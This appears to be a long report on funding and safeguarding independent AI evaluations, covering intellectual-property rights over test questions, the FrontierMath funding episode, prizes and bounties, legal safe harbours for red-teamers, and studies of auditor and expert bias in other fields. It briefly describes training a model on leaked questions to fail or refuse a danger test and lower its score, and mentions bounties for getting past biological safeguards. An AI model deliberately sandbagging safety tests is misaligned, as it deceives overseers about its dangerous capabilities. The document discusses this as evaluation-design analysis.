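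EU law protects some collections of facts. Someone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can, for 15 years, stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The maker has to be based in the EU. The UK has its own version, and the US has no equivalent.

The European Court of Justice narrowed this right in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004). The Board spent about £4 million a year on a database of races, horses and riders, and the bookmaker William Hill displayed some of the data on its website. The Court held that the right protects investment in finding and collecting existing material, but not the cost of creating the data. The Board lost because it had created its lists of runners itself.

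An evaluator that writes 300 questions has likewise created its data. Its test scores may also count as created data, since they did not exist before it ran the test. A person who collects published scores from dozens of system cards has a stronger claim to the database right, so the right would tend to benefit the compiler rather than the evaluator that paid for the tests. The right could also make models harder to compare if the compiler charged for the collection.

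### Trade secrecy

Trade secrecy suits test questions best because the questions are valuable mainly while developers have not seen them. In the US, the owner has to take reasonable steps to keep the questions secret and show that they have economic value because others do not know them. The owner can then sue someone who steals the questions or breaks a promise to keep them confidential. The law does not protect against someone who independently writes similar questions, and a court cannot make a leaked question secret again.

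Developers restrict what evaluators may see to protect their own secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, explain that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words might work out details of its size and architecture. An evaluator that tests several companies could also carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and suggest managing the risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where evaluators can read documents on site. These protections need not cover the test's findings. A developer can reasonably keep its architecture secret for years, but if the same agreement lets it suppress the findings, the public loses most of the benefit of the test. Redaction terms for embedded evaluators are meant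 to protect secrets without letting the developer suppress findings.

### Whether excluding others reduces testing

One objection to all these rights is that they raise money by keeping people out, while safety usually improves when more people test. The objection is weaker if the test would not exist without the income.

Suppose a bank of biology questions costs $400,000 to write, which is METR's estimate for the Virology Capabilities Test. Five developers would each pay up to $100,000 to use it, and 15 universities and small evaluators would each pay up to $5,000. If the owner charges everyone $100,000, the five developers pay $500,000 in total and the owner makes a $100,000 profit, but the other 15 cannot use it. If the owner charges everyone $5,000, all 20 use it, but the revenue is only $100,000, so nobody would have written the questions for profit. Charging developers $100,000 and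 everyone else nothing also brings in $500,000 and lets all 20 use it.

So the objection is persuasive against a single high price but much weaker against a price that varies with the user. It is strongest when a donor or government has already paid for the test, because exclusive rights then only keep testers out. It also applies more to patents than to copyright, since a patent on a method can stop people from using it even if they wrote every question themselves.

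The example assumes that developers want the test. A developer that expects to ignore a bad result has no reason to pay $100,000 for the questions, whatever rights their author holds. The owner also has to replace the question bank when it stops being useful, and would have to collect the $500,000 again for each new version.

### Open, restricted and paid test licences

The most permissive test licences are open-source licences, like the one for AISI's Inspect, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the software. An open licence earns nothing directly, but it saves each new evaluator the cost of building the same tools and makes results easier to reproduce. It is better suited to the software that runs tests than to the test questions, which end up in training data once they are on the public internet. An evaluator can also offer the same software free to researchers and charge companies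 that want support or different terms.

Hazardous biology questions need tighter licence terms. A question about why an attempt to grow a virus failed may help someone trying to grow one, and the reference answer may help even more. A restricted licence can limit access to named staff at approved institutions, forbid them to train models on the material and require them to report leaks. The owner could charge for access, but ability to pay should not decide who gets it, because a government laboratory that cannot pay is a better choice than a rich applicant with poor security.

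The parties also have to decide what each will share. If the developer runs the test, the evaluator must trust it with the questions, whereas if the evaluator runs it, the developer may have to expose more of the model. Even ordinary online access sends every question to the developer's computers. Charnock and colleagues describe secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could let an evaluator work with a model without exposing sensitive information. But the tools need to be more efficient, and current enclaves require all the parties to be online at once.

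Leaked test questions can greatly raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can answer 30% of them without having seen them before. If the developer trains it on the answers to 40 questions, it gets those 40 right plus 30% of the other 60, for a score of 58. But a developer may want a low score on a danger test, and if it trains the model to fail or refuse the same 40 questions, the score falls to 18. The model's underlying skill doesn't change in either case.

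Secrecy prevents this, but it also keeps readers from checking whether the answer key is right, whether the questions really test for the advertised danger, and whether the evaluator dropped questions that gave awkward results. An evaluator can publish sample questions, release retired ones and let an outside specialist inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set before testing, so that the inspector can later confirm that nobody changed it. These steps help, but readers still have to trust the inspector.

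### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The terms of its contract with a developer became public, so it is one of the best available examples of what can happen when a developer owns a test, even though it does not measure a dangerous capability.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owns the problems and has the questions and solutions, except the solutions to 50 held-back problems. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

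Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on the benchmark in its demonstration, while Epoch reported scores below 2% for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Epoch disclosed the partnership at that point but did not explain who owned the problems or had access to them.

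A contractor for Epoch then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who had contributed problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later said that the agreement restricted public disclosure but did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Some contributors might have refused to take part or asked for different terms had they known.

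The promise not to train on the problems was also weak. Besiroglu described it as a "verbal agreement" in a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and nothing in Epoch's account contradicts this, but outsiders had no good way to check. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but he wrote in a comment quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it tested the model on the held-back problems.

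Besiroglu had cited the held-back set of problems as an additional safeguard, but a forum user pointed in *bruce's Shortform* to a statement by Glazer that the set did not yet exist. Epoch confirmed in its clarification that it was still finalising the set.

Even a finished set of 50 held-back problems can detect only large gains from having seen the other problems. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will fall between about 13% and 37% roughly 95% of the time. A gain of ten percentage points could easily go unnoticed within that range. Detecting it reliably would take several hundred held-back problems, at least as many as OpenAI originally commissioned.

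Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future, including in further work that OpenAI had commissioned. That is a real improvement, but it does not change who owns the questions. Ownership could matter more for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a developer that owned the questions could refuse to let a rival evaluator check a reassuring result. A safer contract would leave ownership with the evaluator, prohibit in writing any training on the questions, allow the evaluator to name the funder immediately, and require a held-back set of questions before anyone announces a score.

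### Protected sales as a reward for testing

A government can also reward testing by giving a company more time without competition. Drug makers had rarely tested adult drugs on children. In 1997 Congress began to offer them an extra six months of protection from generic competitors if they carried out studies in children. The extra protection can be worth a lot because it covers sales to adults too.

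The incentive produced a lot of research. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* counts more than 300 studies and 148 changes to drug labels between 1998 and May 2008.

A 2007 JAMA study by Li and colleagues estimated the costs and returns for nine drugs. The Hospitalist reported that the median cost of answering one request from the regulator was $12.3 million, with a range of $5.1 million to $43.8 million. The median net benefit to the company was $134.3 million. One drug lost $8.9 million and another gained $507.9 million, because the reward depended on the drug's sales and had little to do with the cost or value of the studies. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, written from the industry's perspective, reports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the programme overpaid for studies of blockbuster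 drugs.

The studies were often useful. Eight of the nine drugs received new labels, and Li and colleagues noted that several of the changes concerned serious safety problems or a lack of effectiveness in children. It is unclear whether patients and insurers had to pay so much for the studies.

Later figures support the same conclusion. *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* reports that Sinha and colleagues examined 141 trials in 2018, found a median cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176.0 million, and suggested that policymakers consider paying for such studies directly. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* examined four drugs whose trials cost their makers $156 million in total. The extra protection brought in about $1.24 billion, or nearly $8 for every dollar spent on trials. Only one of the four drugs gained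 approval for use in children.

Two features of the programme would be worth copying for AI. The regulator's request sets out what the company has to study, so the company does not choose an easy question itself. The company also earns the protection whatever the trials find, so it has less reason to hide a bad result.

The reward itself is much harder to transfer to AI. A generic drug is a copy of the original, and the government can delay it by extending existing protection. Rival AI developers build different models that do similar things, so a government would have to ban products that are not copies. Suppose a six-month ban let a developer earn an extra $100 million a month. Customers would pay an extra $600 million, 250 times the $2.4 million it might cost to pay for the tests directly. A government might have safety reasons to slow the release of competing models, but it would not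 need to give one company a monopoly to do so.

As a smaller reward, governments could temporarily favour models that had completed an approved set of tests when buying AI. If they introduced operating licences, they could also offer the developer a faster licensing decision on a later model. US drug regulators already issue vouchers for faster review, which companies can sell. But a voucher for AI would be valuable only if ordinary review were slow, and a regulator should not rush its review of a dangerous model because the developer had tested an earlier one well.

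The government could instead protect the evaluator by requiring developers to use and pay for its test for a fixed period. This would give the evaluator an income without restricting the sale of models. But everyone would then rely on one test and miss the same dangers, so the government should probably keep the period short and let other evaluators challenge the results.

### Prizes, bounties and advance purchase

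A prize pays for success without giving the winner any right to exclude others. A foundation could offer $3 million for the best new test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and then publish the winning test. If each team spends $500,000 and has an equal chance of winning, the expected prize covers a team's costs as long as no more than six teams enter. With six teams, total spending is $3 million and the foundation gets the best of six attempts. A prize makes sense when nobody knows which approach will work, but less sense for something like the Active Site trial, where the design is fairly clear and few organisations could spend $1.9 million in the hope of winning it back.

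A bounty pays whoever finds a particular flaw. Suppose a developer offers $25,000 for a reliable way around its biological safeguards. A tester who expects a 5% chance of success from 100 hours of work can expect $12.50 an hour. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the expected pay falls to $2.50 an hour, and many testers will stop trying. An unclaimed bounty could therefore mean that the safeguards are strong or that nobody thought they were worth attacking. Paying testers for their time and adding a bonus for success would give a more informative result.

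In an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to buy something that does not yet exist if it meets agreed standards. For example, a group of governments could promise $150,000 for each of the first 20 uses of a new biology test, once an independent panel had found it valid. An evaluator that expected to spend $2 million on development could use the $3 million promise to raise money, and the governments would pay nothing if the test was never validated. They would also avoid the problem Arrow identified with selling information, because they would pay for a test that met a standard and would not have to judge the value of a finding they had not seen.

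The best-known example is from 2009, when donors committed $1.5 billion to increase what manufacturers could earn from pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The disease was well understood, and companies already had vaccines in late development. An AI funder would have to specify a good test before knowing what the next models could do, and the test might be obsolete before the twentieth use. A shorter commitment, or one with money set aside for updates, would reduce that risk.

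### Legal protection for testers

Some evaluators already have the time and skill to test public models but worry that the developer will retaliate. Protecting these evaluators costs a developer far less than commissioning the same work.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that terms of service often prohibited what red-teaming requires, such as getting past a model's safeguards. A company could suspend a tester's account or, in principle, sue. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and lost subscriptions could quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

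These threats also affect which tests people run. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers concentrated on OpenAI's widely used models, where enforcement was often lax, and on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking an account. Some might also choose milder attacks to avoid trouble. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people already doing such research, so it cannot establish how common the problem was, and it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

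Several developers already had bug bounties and some legal protection for security researchers, but these mainly covered traditional flaws such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic kept "sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith, so a researcher's protection depended on the company they were investigating.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who followed its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore those it suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy, report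 flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Universities or other independent bodies could decide which researchers qualified, to keep developers from favouring friendly ones. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The proposal could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. It also would not give outsiders access to unreleased models or versions without safeguards, which they need for many dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after seeing a draft, but Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear.

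Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years. Researchers separately asked for one that would cover testing generative AI for harmful outputs, such as biased or sexually explicit material. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the work but might apply to certain prompts. Opponents called the request too broad and premature.

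In October 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the request. It agreed that the research was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption would not change. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the decision was not a judgement on the policy behind the research.

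The Copyright Office's reasoning helped testers more than the result did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* noted that the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201 on their own. That removes some legal risk, but a tester who complies with copyright law can still break a developer's terms of service or lose an account.

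The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes the next round, which is now under way. The Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend all but the one on repairing medical devices. The exemption for good-faith security research is listed in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it should continue until October 2030. The Office has also grouped requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026, and the last on March 22, 2027.

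Europe has moved closer to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers that sign should not retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow set rules. They also should not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. Signing is voluntary, and developers still set the criteria for giving evaluators free access. Researchers elsewhere mostly still depend on each developer's policy, which the developer can change.

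## Controlled experiments on who pays the inspector

When a client chooses its inspector and gets a flattering report, the client may have influenced the inspector or picked one who already agreed with it. These explanations are hard to separate in studies of real markets. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* makes this point about court cases, where many studies have found that experts favour the side that hired them but cannot determine why. In an experiment, researchers assign inspectors to clients at random, which rules out the client's choice as an explanation.

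Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on who pays AI evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) still calls for research on when, why and how these evaluators can be swayed. The experiments below come from other fields and involved pollution auditors, forensic psychologists, accountants and paid volunteers.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

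In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, because auditors needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report.

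Audit prices suggested that the system was not working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, and at that price some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They studied all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random 233 followed new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

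- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

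Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the factories still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were often false. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the repeat checks, 19% of factories fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. The repeat checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so some auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

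The table gives the share of readings within the limit for all the pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

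About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that the four economists belong to, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

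The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution and many were still over the limit afterwards. This fits the way the regulator punished violations. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of its actions when pollution was above ten times the limit, but under 10% for readings up to 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

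Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at around $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the central pool contributed

The experiment does not show what paying inspectors from a central fund would have done alone, though it is sometimes taken as proof that they should be paid that way. The researchers tested all four parts together because the sample was too small to test them separately. The new rules also nearly doubled the average fee, so the effect of the money's source cannot be separated from the effect of the amount.

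Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would have worked well separately. If a pool pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, auditors have a reason to build a reputation for leniency. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

Weaker evidence suggests that the checks and the accuracy pay mattered. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Firms also became more accurate at factories under the old rules after a recent repeat check. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

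Gujarat has since adopted a version in which the factories pay again. Since 2015, software has assigned the auditors at random and each factory has paid a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. The scheme also includes repeat checks by academic auditors, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Because the factories choose neither the auditor nor the fee, this might preserve most of the benefit, but neither organisation reports an evaluation of the statewide scheme. 3ie thinks the reform was politically possible partly because everyone involved, including the factories and auditors, agreed that the old system was failing.

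### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known their numbers were false. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, studied professionals with much less reason to cheat. They offered 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard scales for assessing sex offenders, in return for some paid consulting work. About three weeks later, 108 returned to do the work.

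According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer then told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked to them for 15 minutes about the case from that side's point of view. After he left, the experts scored the same case files, for $100 each. Only four guessed that the job was not real.

On a 40-point psychopathy scale, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence in each of the three main cases. Across all possible pairs of a prosecution expert and a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs, which ordinary disagreement would produce less than 3% of the time. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which would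 put about 80% of the prosecution experts above the average defence expert if scores were normally distributed.

The second scale, the Static-99R, leaves less to judgement, and the effect there was smaller but still present. This suggests that an AI test with automatic marking would be less vulnerable to this effect than expert red-teaming, though someone still has to choose the questions and decide what the score means.

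Both groups received the same pay whatever scores they gave, so the experiment did not test bribery. It also didn't isolate the effect of payment, because the lawyer's short talk could have caused much of the gap between the groups' scores. It had no neutral group, so the gap could have come from the prosecution experts scoring too high, the defence experts scoring too low, or both.

Not every expert showed the bias, and those who did may not have known it. When the researchers later sent participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to the bias, participants tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones. A rule requiring evaluators to declare known biases would miss those they don't recognize in themselves.

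Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous child abuse case and asked how credible the allegation was. Each participant received a hiring letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average ratings were about 20 for the defence group, 27 for the alleged victim's group and 28 for the court group. These differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060).

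The hiring party did have a small effect on which evidence participants considered most important. Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer (p = 0.047). Otzipka and Volbert planned for 206 participants but could not find enough qualified people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings. A structured method for weighing competing explanations made no significant difference to the ratings or the choice of evidence.

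Two earlier teams used the same case materials, but only one produced the bias. In that team's experiments, telling people to consider evidence on both sides did not remove it. Otzipka and Volbert also describe an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which experts leaned towards the hiring side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. Across these studies, the effect seems real but much less dependable than it would from the 2013 result alone.

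### Auditors and advisers in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can change one part of an arrangement at a time. *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004) changed who could hire and fire the auditor in a simulated market. Auditors violated their independence less often when investors, rather than the company's managers, had that power. The experiment gives more direct evidence than the Gujarat experiment about the effect of who selects the auditor, though participants in a laboratory market have far less at stake than an audit firm with a large client.

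Removing the reward for a favourable answer may not be enough. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The auditors' own valuations also differed in the expected direction, but not significantly.

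The auditors were probably on their guard. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The second experiment varied the advisers' pay. Volunteers played buyers and sellers of a company, each with an adviser. Some advisers received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could receive up to $10 in future business from the client. After advising the client, each adviser gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value. The experimenters told them to be impartial and paid a bonus if the estimate was close to the value a panel of accounting and finance professors had given, which was $14 million.

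The sellers' advisers privately estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The type of pay made no significant difference to this gap, so advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. The advisers also underestimated their bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

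The experiment had only 56 advisers, about nine for each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a substantial effect of pay. Pay did change what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's own valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. The changes they suggested usually made the figure even more favourable to the client.

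In a third experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee and the researchers varied how well advisers knew their clients. The private estimates were again biased. The average bias was $1.4 million among advisers who never met their clients and $3.5 million among the rest, but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

This means a flat fee would remove one reason for an AI evaluator to please the developer, but the evaluator might still think like a member of the developer's team. The forensic experts leaned towards whichever side they thought had hired them, so an evaluator working for a funder that expects to find danger might also be too ready to find it.

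### How much applies to AI evaluation

Auditors in Gujarat were selling reports for less than the cost of the work, and there is no sign that this is common among AI evaluators. The Gujarat results are therefore harder to apply to AI, where a similar reform would probably remove fewer deliberate falsehoods. The experiments with forensic experts and advisers are more relevant to honest evaluators who have to interpret ambiguous evidence.

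Accuracy is also much harder to check for an AI model than for a factory. A factory's emissions have a true value, and a second team can measure them at the same chimney. A low score on an AI evaluation may mean that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that the evaluator failed to bring it out. Suppose one evaluator reports that a model completes 10% of a set of hacking tasks. If a second evaluator with better tools gets it to complete 40%, the first clearly missed something. But if the second also gets 10%, both may have missed the same thing, and a bonus for agreement would reward them for it.

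One way around this is to plant something for the evaluator to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A developer could train a harmless but well-hidden skill into a copy of its model, and a funder could pay evaluators partly according to how often they found it. The test would then have a known right answer, but it would require the developer's cooperation, and an evaluator that is good at finding planted skills might still miss ones nobody planted.

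Random assignment would also be weaker because there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can run a particular biology test, and each of a developer's next three models is assigned to one of them at random, an evaluator that has just tested the developer's model has a 70% chance of being assigned to that developer again. With 42 evaluators, it would be 7%. An evaluator that expects to return soon has more reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Frequent changes would also be wasteful if each new team had to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor has to learn a client's books.

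The largest difference is probably that AI developers control access to their models. A central pool can protect an evaluator's fee after a bad report but not its access, a worry that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also raises. Gujarat's factories were legally required to submit an audit and risked closure if they did not, although around 30% still failed to submit one each year. Where AI testing is voluntary, a developer can refuse an evaluator it dislikes, whoever is paying.

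Repeat checks have the same problem. The engineering colleges could turn up unannounced, but a second AI evaluator would need the developer to provide the same version of the model. A funder could get part of the benefit by having another team re-score the saved records of the first test. That would catch errors in scoring and interpretation, but not whether the first team tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous capability.

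Researchers could also use saved test records to run a fairly cheap direct experiment on AI evaluators. They could give the same records to about a hundred biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists and randomly assign each one to be told that a developer, a government or a charity had commissioned the review, or to be told nothing about the client. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators disclose how they were paid, what their contracts restricted and whether they had performance incentives. Such disclosures would help researchers use realistic terms in the experiment. Each forensic expert earned $400 or less, so paying 108 participants at the same rate would cost at most $43,200. Even at ten times that rate, the payments would total less than a quarter of the cost of the Active Site trial.

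## Evidence from credit ratings, drug trials, company audits and crash tests

The experiments used random assignment, but all except the one in Gujarat involved small sums and short jobs. Rating agencies, drug companies, auditors and safety inspectors have worked under different payment arrangements for decades, with far more money at stake. Those arrangements were not assigned at random, so every comparison between them has at least one rival explanation. The evidence also comes from other industries, and only some of its lessons apply to AI.

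### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for these opinions. In 1970 Moody's began charging bond issuers instead, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In the years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this overlap as a natural experiment. They studied corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and found that, while only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that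 this rise cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or had weaker credit. Conflicts of interest should be strongest for these bonds, so the pattern suggests bias. However, an agency that works for the issuer may also see confidential information and rate the bond more accurately. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) makes this case using both agencies' switches to issuer payment. The more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits, and those agencies became better and quicker at predicting default than investor-paid agencies.

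Confidential information would probably matter most for weaker borrowers too, so the pattern Jiang and colleagues found fits either explanation, and both could be partly right. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, since working closely with a developer can get them better access but also give them a reason to please it.

Later studies of investor-paid agencies also have mixed results. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, and they ranked borrowers less accurately. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared another investor-paid agency, Egan-Jones, with three issuer-paid ones. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Qin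 and Zhou concluded that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings.

Investors have their own reasons to want a generous rating. US regulators use ratings to decide how much capital insurers must hold against their bonds, with riskier bonds requiring more. An insurer would therefore like a bond that pays high interest but has a good rating. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022) reports that Egan-Jones gave more favourable ratings to higher-yielding bonds, especially the kinds that insurers usually buy. An AI customer that needed a clean evaluation to satisfy its own regulator or insurer might put similar pressure on an evaluator.

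Investor-paid agencies have stayed small. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, attributes this partly to investors who use the ratings without paying for them. But a small independent agency may still improve a large one's ratings. Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid rival, began covering that company. Xia thinks S&P became more worried about its reputation. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, though, so other changes at those companies may explain some of the improvement.

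The worst failure involved mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors from the repayments on a pool of home loans. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over these bonds' inflated ratings, which contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's nearly $864 million in 2017.

According to a summary on the Review of Finance website, 0.51% of the corporate bonds that Moody's had rated A defaulted, compared with 26.97% of structured finance products with the same rating, such as mortgage-backed securities. Issuers paid for both kinds of rating, so payment alone cannot explain the gap. Structured products were newer and more complex, and a few large banks arranged many of them, which gave each bank more influence over the agencies. Frontier AI evaluation resembles structured finance more than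 ordinary corporate bonds, because it also involves new products and a few large clients.

### Drug trials

A drug manufacturer usually pays for the trials of its own drug and often designs and runs them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

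The evidence on harmful side effects came from only four papers and was too limited to show a difference either way (interval 0.64 to 2.93).

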